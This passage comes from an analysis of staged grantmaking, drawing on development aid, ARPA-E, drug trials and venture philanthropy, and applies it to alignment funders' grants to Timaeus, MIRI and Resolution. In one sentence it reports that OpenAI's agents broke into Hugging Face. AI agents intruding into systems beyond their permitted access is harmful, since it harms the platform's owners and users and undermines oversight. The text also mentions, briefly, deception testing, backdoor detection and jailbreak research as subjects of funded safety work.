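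Allocating credit by share of spending avoids counting the same benefit twice, but as Kremer notes, it does not establish what would have happened without DIV. If the glasses would have spread anyway, DIV contributed close to nothing, and if its grant was decisive, 5% of the credit is far too low. Kremer also discloses an interest, since he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. Even if the return were nine-tenths lower, the portfolio's benefits would still have covered its cost.

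The estimate is much better evidence for making many small bets than for putting more money into the successful ones. Only two of the 41 innovations, software for community health workers and report cards for voters, received a second award in this period. The software became one of the five successes that Kremer and colleagues counted, so in that case a seed grant led to a larger grant and then to large benefits. But most Stage 2 projects came with evidence from elsewhere. The share of innovations that reached a million people did not differ by a statistically significant amount between stages, and the single Stage 3 award, for dispensers that treat drinking water in East Africa, reached far fewer people per dollar than the pilots did.

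Prior evidence seems to have mattered. The IMF's *Economics and Innovation* (2024), an essay by Kremer, reports that 63% of the innovations that had already been tested in a randomised trial reached more than a million people, compared with 12% of the others. If those percentages refer to the same 41 innovations, they represent about five out of eight and four out of 33. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide, but the tested innovations were probably also older and had better-connected teams.

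DIV did escalate in later years. It helped pay for trials in India of Teaching at the Right Level, which groups pupils by what they can already do instead of by age. The results encouraged USAID's staff in Zambia to support the method there, and DIV awarded a Stage 3 grant to expand it. By its closure, DIV had made 327 investments and paid for more than 150 randomised trials, according to the Center for Global Development. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of returns for all of these investments that separates follow-on awards from first awards.

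Despite its good results, DIV closed when the Trump administration ordered USAID to stop work in early 2025, as Devex's *New fund revives USAID's 'discovery engine' outside of government* recounts. Grantees lost their next payments for reasons unrelated to their progress, a clear case of financing risk. In February 2026 DIV's former leaders reopened it as a charity, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two donors, including Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2026) reports that $20 million of this went to former recipients, and that the fund hopes to give $25 million a year, a little over half of what DIV spent inside USAID.

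The new fund's first call for applications, DIV Fund's *Request For Proposals*, is unusually explicit about what a project must show to qualify for each stage. A pilot can receive up to $200,000 based on a good argument if a prototype exists and hundreds or thousands of people will use it. For up to $500,000, the applicant must have completed a successful pilot and be ready for a randomised trial or an equally rigorous test. For up to $1.5 million, the applicant must have proof that the innovation causes the improvement and a convincing case that it would be good value at scale. Projects that intend to sell something can offer evidence of demand instead. Applicants can enter at any stage, so they do not need to start with the fund's own seed money.

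The Stage 3 limit is now a tenth of what it was under USAID. Like the Energy Department, the fund relies on others to pay for most of the expansion, and it asks even Stage 1 applicants to say who might eventually pay, whether a government, a charity or customers.

Like an alignment funder, DIV cares about benefits to the world and accepts that most projects will fail, but the work it funds is very different. A researcher can count road accidents in minibuses with and without stickers, and the results from a few thousand minibuses are a fair guide to the results in 40,000. An alignment method that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones precisely because they are more capable.

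### Milestones at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, or ARPA-E, is closer to alignment research in its daily work. This branch of the Energy Department funds energy technologies too risky for industry to develop alone. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined its first six years, with access to internal data that Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney had analysed. The average award was $2.3 million, and projects lasted from six months to four years. Before work began, each team agreed technical milestones with a programme director, an expert who usually served for three years and had wide freedom to choose and manage projects. About half of the projects would not have been funded if the agency had followed outside reviewers' scores.

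Each quarter the director met the team and rated its progress green, yellow or red. Red meant that the project had missed an important milestone and might not recover. Of the ratings, 55% were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A red project had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating in the next quarter, so automatically stopping projects after one red rating would have ended many that recovered.

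Directors treated a missed milestone as a reason to investigate. They might lower, postpone or drop a target that had been too ambitious, or raise later targets for a team that was meeting them too easily. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share with any change to their milestones is probably higher, because the database did not record changes to the wording or date of an existing milestone. The agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early. On average, it extended projects by half a year and increased their budgets by $0.2 million, or about 9%.

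*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes these powers as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project, which most public research programmes do not give their staff. ARPA-E is a good example of close supervision, but an average budget increase of 9% is an adjustment to a project's plan, far smaller than a scale-up grant. The ratings are also less reliable as evidence because the director who rated a project could change its milestones, so a project could turn green without any improvement in the work. The National Academies found it difficult to tell whether a change of milestone had caused a change of rating.

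ARPA-E also reduced financing risk. Congress could eliminate its budget in any year, so the agency set aside the full cost of each project at the start, often for three years. Teams knew the later money existed, and the agency kept the right to stop, so it could still act on bad news. In Roth's model, a similar approach makes sense when a founder can be trusted to return unspent money. ARPA-E needed less trust because its directors checked progress every three months.

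Studies of the results disagree. ITIF (2017), a technology policy institute in Washington, found that companies with ARPA-E money raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports a later study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared 25 start-ups from the agency's first group of awards with 1,262 others. It found limited success in bringing technologies to market. Goldstein and the agency's managers agreed that ARPA-E was doing its own job well, but said that promising technologies needed further programmes and market incentives. Another public funder sometimes continued the support. The department's fossil energy office, for example, took up three of the 15 projects ARPA-E had funded on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants.

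ARPA-E's reliance on one expert's judgment has an advantage over the committees that renew most scientific grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied renewals at the National Institutes of Health, which funds most academic medical research in the United States, and found that risky grants were renewed at markedly lower rates than safer ones. The penalty was larger for new areas of research and for inexperienced investigators, both common in alignment research. Some of the penalty might be justified, since risky work fails more often, but scientists who expect to be penalized will choose safer projects from the start.

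A battery team and its director can agree on how much energy a cell must store per kilogram, and a cell that meets the target is clearly more useful than one that does not. An alignment funder can copy the quarterly meetings and the freedom to revise targets, but will often be less sure that meeting a target means progress on alignment.

### Drug trials

Drug development takes longer to earn revenue than almost any other business, yet investors put large sums into it in stages. The law requires a company to test a new drug on people in three phases before a regulator will consider approving it. The table combines average costs from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, with success rates for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

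| Step | What it tests | Average cost | Chance of moving on | Chance of eventual approval before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | $25m | 52% | 8% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | $59m | 29% | 15% |
| Phase 3 | Benefit and side effects, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients | $255m | 58% | 52% |
| Review | The regulator's reading of the evidence | – | 91% | 91% |

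Suppose a company has 100 drugs ready for Phase 1. If it stops each one at its first failure, 52 will go on to Phase 2 and about 15 to Phase 3. The trials will cost about $9.4 billion and lead to about eight approvals. If the company put all 100 through every phase, the trials would cost about $34 billion and produce few additional approvals. Staging saves nearly three-quarters of the money because the cheap tests come first and only drugs with an even chance of approval reach the most expensive one.

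Phase 2 is the most selective stage of clinical trials. Passing it raises a drug's chance of approval from 15% to 52%, while passing Phase 1 raises it only from 8% to 15%. Even so, four in ten drugs that enter Phase 3 fail there after good results in both earlier phases, so false positives remain common despite decades of refinement to the tests.

Investors keep funding drug development for two reasons. First, companies must usually state in advance what a trial will measure, and an independent regulator judges the final results, so companies cannot lower a target as easily as an ARPA-E director could. Second, patients, insurers and governments will pay for the drug if it works, and large drug companies will often buy a small company after a good Phase 2 trial to own those future sales. Investors can therefore put a price on each result years before the first sale. An alignment agenda could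 in principle have fixed tests and independent judges, but it has no equivalent of these buyers.

### The idea in charity

Philanthropists were discussing venture capital as a model long before anyone applied it to AI. Christine Letts, William Ryan and Allen Grossman made the best-known case in their *Harvard Business Review* article *Virtuous Capital* (1997), arguing that foundations paid for new programmes but neglected the organisations that ran them. A foundation would typically support a project for a year or two, then leave the charity to look for money elsewhere. Venture capitalists stayed for years, helped recruit managers, and planned from the start for later investors. Letts and colleagues wanted foundations to make larger and longer grants, work more closely with grantees, and agree on measures of performance, an approach that became known as venture philanthropy. It borrowed more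 from the way venture capitalists work with companies between funding rounds than from the practice of funding in rounds.

Some experienced grantmakers thought the comparison was misleading. Bruce Sievers, who ran a foundation in San Francisco, replied in *If Pigs Had Wings* (1997) that charities have no equivalent of profit, and that a funder who insists on one will favour whatever is easy to count. Mark Kramer, a former venture capitalist, called venture capital and philanthropy a bad fit in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* in 1999. The fit is poor partly because the incentives differ. A venture capitalist who backs the wrong company loses money and may be unable to raise another fund, whereas a foundation with an endowment can make poor grants for decades without anyone forcing it to change. A company's founder also gets rich if the investors do, so both want the same result, but a foundation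 and its grantees have no similar shared interest.

DIV answers part of this criticism, since it found outcomes worth counting. The objection about incentives is harder to answer. A programme officer who recommended a seed grant has reasons to judge its results favourably, and can call it a success without any outside investor having to put in money at a higher price.

Blue Meridian Partners is the most ambitious attempt to scale up charities on these principles. It began in 2016 within the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation in New York and pools money from wealthy donors to help poor children and families in the United States. It can commit up to $200 million to one organisation over about a decade, but pays in steps as the organisation meets agreed targets for growth and performance. Youth Villages, which helps young people leaving foster care, received a first commitment of $36 million out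 of a possible $200 million. A randomised trial of about 1,300 young people had already found that its programme modestly improved their earnings and housing, but not their education or their involvement in crime. Blue Meridian starts roughly where DIV's third stage does, with a proven programme and a plan to expand it, so its later payments depend more on whether the organisation can grow than on whether its idea is right.

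Programmes can still disappoint after they expand. Blue Meridian also backed the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit first-time mothers on low incomes and was supported by several earlier trials. McConnell and colleagues (2022, *JAMA*) tested the programme on 5,670 women in South Carolina and found that it did not reduce premature births or other poor outcomes at birth. The visits may still have other benefits that take longer to measure, such as fewer injuries to children. But few charities had better evidence before they expanded, and a scale-up grant for an alignment agenda would almost always rest on weaker evidence.

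In 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a two-step scheme separate from its alignment grants. Its *Request for Proposals* invites people to set up or expand "Launchpad Funds", each of which would give grants to solve one problem in global health and wellbeing, such as lead exposure. A first grant of $200,000 to $10 million pays for up to two years of planning, hiring and perhaps some exploratory grants. Applicants with established ideas can apply for $10 million to $50 million or more over up to three years. Coefficient Giving expects to make at least ten of the smaller grants and three of the larger ones. It says that a first grant doesn't guarantee a second, and that some managers will find that closing makes more sense than continuing.

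At both steps, Coefficient Giving will judge applicants partly on whether they could attract and spend well over $100 million from other donors over the next several years. It wants to prepare for billions of dollars in new philanthropic money that may soon become available, and a fund that nobody else will support cannot grow to the intended size. A seed investor similarly prefers companies that larger investors are likely to fund. But other donors may give because Coefficient Giving has, in which case their interest adds little information about the work itself.

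The call does provide a separate check on value. A fund that spends $100 million should prevent the loss of about a million years of healthy life, each of which Coefficient Giving values at $100,000, or achieve something equally good. This standard is demanding, but a manager and a donor can both apply it to a malaria proposal. Decisions on the smaller grants are due by mid-December 2026 and on the larger ones by May 2027, so nobody can yet say how well the two steps work together.

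### What the successes share

In the programmes with the best results, the first grant produced something an outsider could check before the money ran out. An energy company had a working prototype after nine months, and a DIV grantee had trial results. These results were also close to what the funder ultimately cared about, or earlier research had linked the two. The people who acted on the results often had money of their own. Venture capitalists invested in companies the Energy Department had funded, and governments adopted what DIV had tested.

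Cancer research shows how much the timing of evidence matters. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that companies run far more trials on patients with advanced cancer than on those with early cancer, and very few on prevention. Patients with advanced disease die sooner, so a short trial can show that a drug prolongs their lives. For early cancers, the same proof could take a decade or more, while the patent runs out. Blood cancers are an exception. Regulators accept changes in the blood and bone marrow as evidence that a treatment works, so trials can be short even for patients who will live a long time, and companies do not neglect those patients. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias towards short trials.

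A quick measure can attract funding for work whose benefits are far off, but only if people have reason to trust that it predicts those benefits. Doctors could follow blood cancer patients for years and confirm that those whose bone marrow cleared of cancer lived longer. Alignment researchers can measure many things within a one-year grant, but they cannot yet check those measurements against the behaviour of systems more capable than any that exist.

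## Which alignment grants have grown, and what moved the funders?

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, is the closest thing alignment funding has to a series of venture rounds. It pays people to start or expand organisations that reduce catastrophic risks from AI, including alignment research groups. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three grant sizes.

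| Step | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months | Launch the organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20m to $200m or more | – | Expand an organisation with a strong record, or start a large one with exceptional founders |

The upper limit rises about tenfold at each step. In spite of its name, the pre-seed grant does the job of a seed grant.

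Grantees can ask for the next grant as soon as their work is going well. A team that has tried a few ideas with its pre-seed money and made headway with one may apply for a seed grant within three months. This reduces a drawback of staging, the delay between grants, but it also lets founders choose when the funder judges them, and they will choose a moment when the work looks good. In the earlier example, a bad agenda had a 10% chance of passing its test. If every agenda had three independent chances to pass, 27% of the bad ones would pass at least once. An agenda that passed would then have a 16% chance of success instead of 30%, and the average gain from staging would fall from $16.25 million to about $13.4 million. A funder could reduce this loss by also asking about the months when little went right.

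Coefficient Giving does not name any research result that a team must produce to advance to the next stage, whereas the DIV Fund specifies the evidence it wants at each stage. For a seed grant, the only firm requirement Coefficient Giving adds is a legal entity to receive the money. At the top stage, it expects work that directly addresses a key problem and has a meaningful chance of success. It acknowledges that a charity has no rising revenue to show that its work is succeeding, and that experts in AI safety disagree about basic assumptions.

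Coefficient Giving is much more specific about founders, and wants people with strong technical ability, research expertise in machine learning, experience of founding organisations, or a record of spotting talent. Promising applicants submit a proposal with their track record and plans, then have a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly afterwards. Its *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress and announces talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals.

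Tailwind is too new for anyone to know what will persuade its staff to move a team from one step to the next. Timaeus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two research groups whose funding grew without formal steps, have longer records.

### Timaeus

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund, a website where regrantors, who award donors' money at their own discretion, look for projects. The team asked for six months of funding to find out whether "developmental interpretability" was a viable research agenda. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms while the network is learning, especially when that structure changes abruptly. It relies on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such models learn.

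The team had produced little research on the agenda itself, which it had only recently published. But it had organised a conference on the theory, attended by about 40 people in person and 140 online, and one member, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, had published dozens of papers in related fields. The group soon became an organisation called Timaeus, and its funding grew as follows.

| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Stated reason or purpose |
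|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | A novel, well-planned agenda and a capable team |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 | General support |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Possible uses of the theory in alignment |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2m | – |
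| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to the merged organisation Resolution | $160m | Rigorous alignment research on a large scale |

Published accounts of these sums differ slightly. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) attributes $455,000 in 2023 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), $426,000 of this came from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, a programme with different reviewers but the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. Manifund also lists grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. The smaller one is evidently the $1,557,000 total for two grants in *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

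In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson explains the first grant from Manifund's point of view. Little work had applied singular learning theory to alignment, the six-month plan was solid, and the work could matter a great deal if its boldest claims were true. Richardson, who joined Manifund's staff after the grant, did not feel able to estimate how likely those claims were to be true. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who gave most of the money, knew more because he had mentored Hoogland in a training programme called MATS. Richardson thinks the main strength of regranting is that donors can benefit from what an expert privately knows about people whom larger funders have never met.

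The next grant was three times as large, but the results of the six-month test cannot explain the increase. The team had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed before the regrantors gave anything, and the money came that autumn, when a project funded in August was still unfinished. The regrantors' public support may have helped. Hoogland told Richardson that other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and was "pretty sure" that this played a significant role. Manifund (2025) also thinks comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, probably helped. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received the money anyway.

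The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method also suits unusual agendas. In 2023 six recommenders each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant, and a computer program let them take turns allocating money. The fund designed this system to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, even if the others are not excited, whereas committees that renew scientific grants tend to disfavour such projects.

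The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant to Timaeus was a quarter smaller than the combined sum from the year before, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The six recommenders in the main group provided the whole grant. No money came from a simulated recommender that averaged the opinions of all twelve people in the round, though perhaps only because the recommenders who favored Timaeus had already given enough.

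Timaeus also asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to carry out four further projects, and received $80,680. In Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), Timaeus reported that it never built its planned detector for hidden "backdoors" in AI models and did not begin the project on jailbreaking. The other two projects changed direction and contributed to several papers. Larger funders, including the AI Security Institute, made up the shortfall. Timaeus grew despite the donors' lukewarm response and the abandoned plans, and a funder who held the team to its original list would have treated some sensible changes of mind as failures.

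Open Philanthropy's grants to Timaeus in 2025 totalled about $3.6 million, six times what Timaeus had raised in 2023. By then, Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. But the reason Open Philanthropy gave publicly for the January grants was that understanding better how training shapes a model's behaviour could lead to valuable applications. In their short explanation, the grantmakers did not mention a finding that changed their minds, though they may have studied the papers closely.

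In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a much larger organisation called Sequent. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that it became Resolution two weeks later because a start-up was already using the name Sequent. Resolution then announced its new funding in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is about 45 times what the same funder had given Timaeus the year before.

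Only part of that increase can be a reward for Timaeus's research. Four of the seven named founders came from Timaeus, but the new organisation is led by Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. At OpenAI and DeepMind, he played an important early role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgments. Resolution will also pursue many ideas besides singular learning theory. Its founders wrote that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed, and that no theory-focused nonprofit had yet affected how developers build the most advanced systems. Their case for a large sum rested on combining several approaches and on using AI to speed up the research, which had only recently become practical. A follow-on grant can therefore grow because of outside changes, even without new results from the original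 agenda.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a better-known but more controversial candidate. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main agenda, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical work on how a reliable artificial agent should reason.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, which technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare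 their impressions.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper stood out as something few computer scientists could have written. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's models. Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and gave $500,000.

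Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything concerned MIRI itself more than the results under review. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when few others were writing about it. It had helped other useful researchers and organisations get started, and it might attract more people to the field. Its staff had also spent much time on the review, which Open Philanthropy thought deserved some payment. The reviewers might also be wrong, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic.

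MIRI had warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have enough time for discussion. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy took the warning seriously but could not think of a better way to judge the work.

Open Philanthropy also said that it expected to increase its support if a convincing argument for the research emerged over the next few years, and that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant after two or three years without one. This was vaguer than a milestone, since Open Philanthropy did not specify what would count as convincing. But it had identified one result to watch, "logical induction", which is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI thought this work, its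 newest, was its most impressive, but had not yet written it up, so the outside academics had not seen it.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI the larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had expected. Its main stated reason was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's logical induction work. The unnamed reviewer cared about AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was highly regarded by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met all three conditions to a similar extent and was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

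The review did not persuade the other advisers, whose opinions on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But Open Philanthropy now had a stronger case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and even a small chance may be enough to justify a grant. If success were worth $600 million and the $3.75 million grant could secure it, the grant would break even at a 0.6% chance of success. A funder whose other grants produce $5 of value for every $1 spent would need a chance of about 3%.

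Relying on the most enthusiastic reviewer is risky, because if each of a dozen independent reviewers has a 10% chance of loving a bad agenda, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. Open Philanthropy's safeguard was the reviewer's unusual combination of qualifications. It said it would not generally make such a grant on the strength of one review, and also cited MIRI's history, distinctive views and shared values. A further reason, unrelated to MIRI's work, was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about a large grant looking like a strong endorsement. It had that worry in 2016 because it had made few other grants in the field, but by 2017 it had made several more.

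The new grant paid $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual sum that Open Philanthropy had refused the year before. MIRI explained in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* that the money was meant to cover half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and depended on its ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided supplying more than half of an organisation's budget to keep it from becoming too dependent on one funder.

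In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant to MIRI, which it later increased to $2,652,500. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses as broadly unchanged. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. While the 2017 and 2019 grants overlapped, they came to roughly $2.6 million a year, so annual support had doubled without any public claim that the research looked better. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750, which brought its general support for MIRI since 2016 to $14.6 million.

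Other funders were more cautious by 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $54,000 for MIRI, less than a sixth of what it recommended for Timaeus. But Resolution, a merged organisation funded at first only by Coefficient Giving, has set up a team to work in the field that Open Philanthropy doubted. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* includes an admission that the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, which is close to what the advisers thought in 2016. The team hopes that AI will help it work faster.

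### Which signals funders used

The evidence that funders cited or seem to have relied on falls into seven kinds.

| Signal | Example | What it helps to judge | Named beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The 2017 review of logical induction | The agenda | Loosely, as part of a stronger case for the research |
| Research results | Timaeus's papers | The agenda and the team | By the researchers, but not as a condition of more money |
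| Endorsement by known researchers | Hubinger's support for Timaeus | Both, in proportions that are hard to separate | No |
| Other funders' money | MIRI's other donors | Neither directly | Yes, as a condition of the 2017 grant |
| Hiring | Resolution's recruitment | The team | Yes, as a condition of part of the 2026 grant |
| Use by AI developers | Neuronpedia's software | The product and the team, and sometimes the agenda | No |
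| Founders' record | Irving's earlier research | The team | Yes, as a criterion in Project Tailwind |

The firmest conditions concerned money and staff. MIRI had to find other donors, and Resolution must recruit successfully and show a need for computing power to receive its full grant. An outsider can easily check such conditions, but a group could meet them while its central idea was failing. They therefore help a funder decide whether an organisation can use more money, but give little evidence of whether its research agenda merits it.

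Expert review came closest to testing an agenda directly. Open Philanthropy's reviewers considered whether MIRI's work was good and, separately, whether it would help make AI safe. Logical induction, for example, could be excellent mathematics and still contribute nothing to alignment. Praise from a machine learning researcher is better evidence that the mathematics is good than that it helps with alignment.

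Endorsements are weaker evidence when they depend on one another. Four regrantors backed Timaeus, but Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* reports that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because Hubinger had done so and recommended the project. All of them may have influenced the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders. In the worked example, one pass raises an agenda's chance of success from 5% to 30%. A second, independent pass would raise it to 77%, while a second reviewer who copied the first would leave it at 30%. The later endorsements of Timaeus probably fall between these two cases, since the later regrantors could also judge the proposal for themselves. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* reports that two other researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, also endorsed the agenda.

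Closeness to the work can both inform and bias an endorser. Hubinger knew Hoogland's abilities from mentoring him, but a mentor may also want a former student to succeed. Dan Hendrycks was closer still to the work he funded as a regrantor. He gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson was less enthusiastic about this grant. The money was well spent, Richardson thought, but it was a weak use of regranting because a donor who trusted the centre could give to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the project was only weeks old and that an earlier grant would have been a better example.

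Funders may give more or less because others are giving. A venture capitalist who hears that another firm is investing may have to hurry to get a share of the round, whereas a philanthropist can let the other donor pay. Manifund calls this "funder chicken", with each donor waiting in the hope that another will pay. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund took Lightspeed's grants into account to avoid giving applicants more than they needed. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced pledges to match what other donors give to a chosen organisation, in an attempt to make outside support a reason for giving. Matching rewards a group for persuading donors, whose reasons may have little to do with its research.

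It is harder for grantees to get AI developers to use their work through persuasion alone. In July 2023 a regrantor gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then a game about AI safety. According to Manifund, its creator abandoned the game and built software for interpretability research that DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Several larger funders later supported the project. The early grant was in effect a bet on the creator, not the game. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received $335,000 from regrantors in 2023 after larger funders had already given it $2 million. It has since grown from eight people to about forty and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

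Developers adopt what helps them with their current models, so their interest will favour tools and tests over theory for future systems. That interest can also come too late to explain a grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Stan describes the investigation as work that the grant had already made possible, so it was not a reason for the grant, though it could well influence the next funding decision.

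Hiring is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Excellent researchers could work elsewhere and often understand a group's agenda better than the funder does, so their decision to join is some evidence that the group is promising. But fast hiring can also be a warning sign. Regrantor Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a group that studies how companies manage AI risks, while sharing a concern that its leaders had little experience for how fast it was growing. Richardson thought more money might therefore do less good there than at a group that lacked only funding.

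A founder's record helps most with a first grant, when funders have little else to go on. It is less useful for a follow-on grant because the funder already knew it when making the first one. Murfet's mathematical papers, for example, were as impressive in 2023 as in 2025. If funders want to learn from the seed grant, they have to give more weight to what it revealed about the team, such as whether the founders chose good problems, recognised their mistakes and recruited capable colleagues.

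### Agendas that did not grow

Timaeus and MIRI attracted attention because their grants grew. Agendas with equally good endorsements and founders may have received one grant and no further attention, and leaving them out makes every signal look more reliable than it is. Suppose eight in ten agendas that grew had the support of a famous researcher. That support would help predict growth if only two in ten of the other agendas had it, but not if eight in ten did.

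The round in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund first supported Timaeus had more than 100 other entries. Several were for alignment or interpretability research by individuals and small teams, including one more grant for developmental interpretability. Orthogonal, a small group that worked on theoretical alignment, was due to receive $713,000 from the fund and its associated programmes, more than Timaeus received from them and the Manifund regrantors combined. In 2023, a funder judging only by grant size would have thought Orthogonal more likely to grow than Timaeus, but Orthogonal does not appear among the fund's published recommendations for 2024. It may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere.

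Manifund's list of its best early grants has the same limitation. Its staff asked an AI model to rank past grants in hindsight, then presented six of the top eight. They argue that a few great successes can justify a whole programme of risky grants. This is a reasonable way to judge a programme's overall return, and Kremer and colleagues estimated DIV's return on the same principle. But a list of successes cannot show which signals would have identified them in advance, because that requires knowing how often the failures gave the same signals.

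Growth is also an imperfect measure of success, since an agenda can look more successful than its predecessors simply because its funders have become richer or bolder. MIRI's support doubled while its main funder's opinion of the research stayed much the same, and Timaeus's largest increase came when Coefficient Giving was making much larger grants than before. Resolution itself cited the growing supply of money as a reason to be more ambitious. Start-ups that sought a Series B during the venture boom had the same advantage.

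Partners at the venture firm that Kerr and colleagues studied scored their first investments when they made them. Alignment funders could do the same with every seed grant and check the scores later. Manifund already publishes many regrantors' reasons when they make a grant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders rate the value of each application numerically. Comparing those early judgments with later grants would show what impresses other funders. To find out what predicts progress on alignment, someone would also have to judge the research years later, without knowing how much money it had attracted.

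## Can a funder write milestones for an alignment agenda?

A funder and a team set a milestone by agreeing, before the team spends its seed grant, on one result that would justify a larger grant and another that would rule it out. With such a milestone, Open Philanthropy would have specified in advance what it meant by a convincing argument for MIRI's research.

A good milestone tests the assumption that the larger grant depends on. Suppose a team wants $20 million to catch deception in advanced AI models by reading their internal activity. The team assumes this activity will reveal deception when the model's words do not. It could publish excellent work on how models represent dates or colours without testing that assumption. A funder who accepted this work as a milestone would pay for the scale-up without knowing whether the assumption is true.

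The test must also be affordable on a seed budget. Cheap experiments use small models, but the assumption is usually about large ones, so the funder has to find a part of the assumption whose failure in a small model would be enough to rule out the agenda.

The team must be able to fail the milestone, so someone should describe, before the work starts, a realistic result after which the funder would not scale up. The grantee should not judge whether the milestone was met, since even ARPA-E's directors, who had less at stake than the teams, could change a project's status to green by changing its targets. The milestone should also be hard to meet without real progress. The best safeguard is to compare the new method with the simplest one that might do the same job, because simple methods can often match impressive results.

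### What Timaeus offered to find out

Timaeus's 2023 Manifund proposal for a six-month test of developmental interpretability nearly included a milestone. The team believed that phase transitions (abrupt changes in how a network computes) dominate training, and that singular learning theory could locate them.

The team planned to begin with two cases that other researchers had already studied: a toy model of superposition, which is a tiny network that shows how networks can store more concepts than they have neurons, and the formation of induction heads, which are components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The team would then take a variety of models with known internal mechanisms and look for transitions, using both the training loss (the model's error on its training data) and quantities from the theory. At each transition, it would work out what had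 changed inside the network and compare this with the mechanisms already found in the finished model, which could have served as a check on the results.

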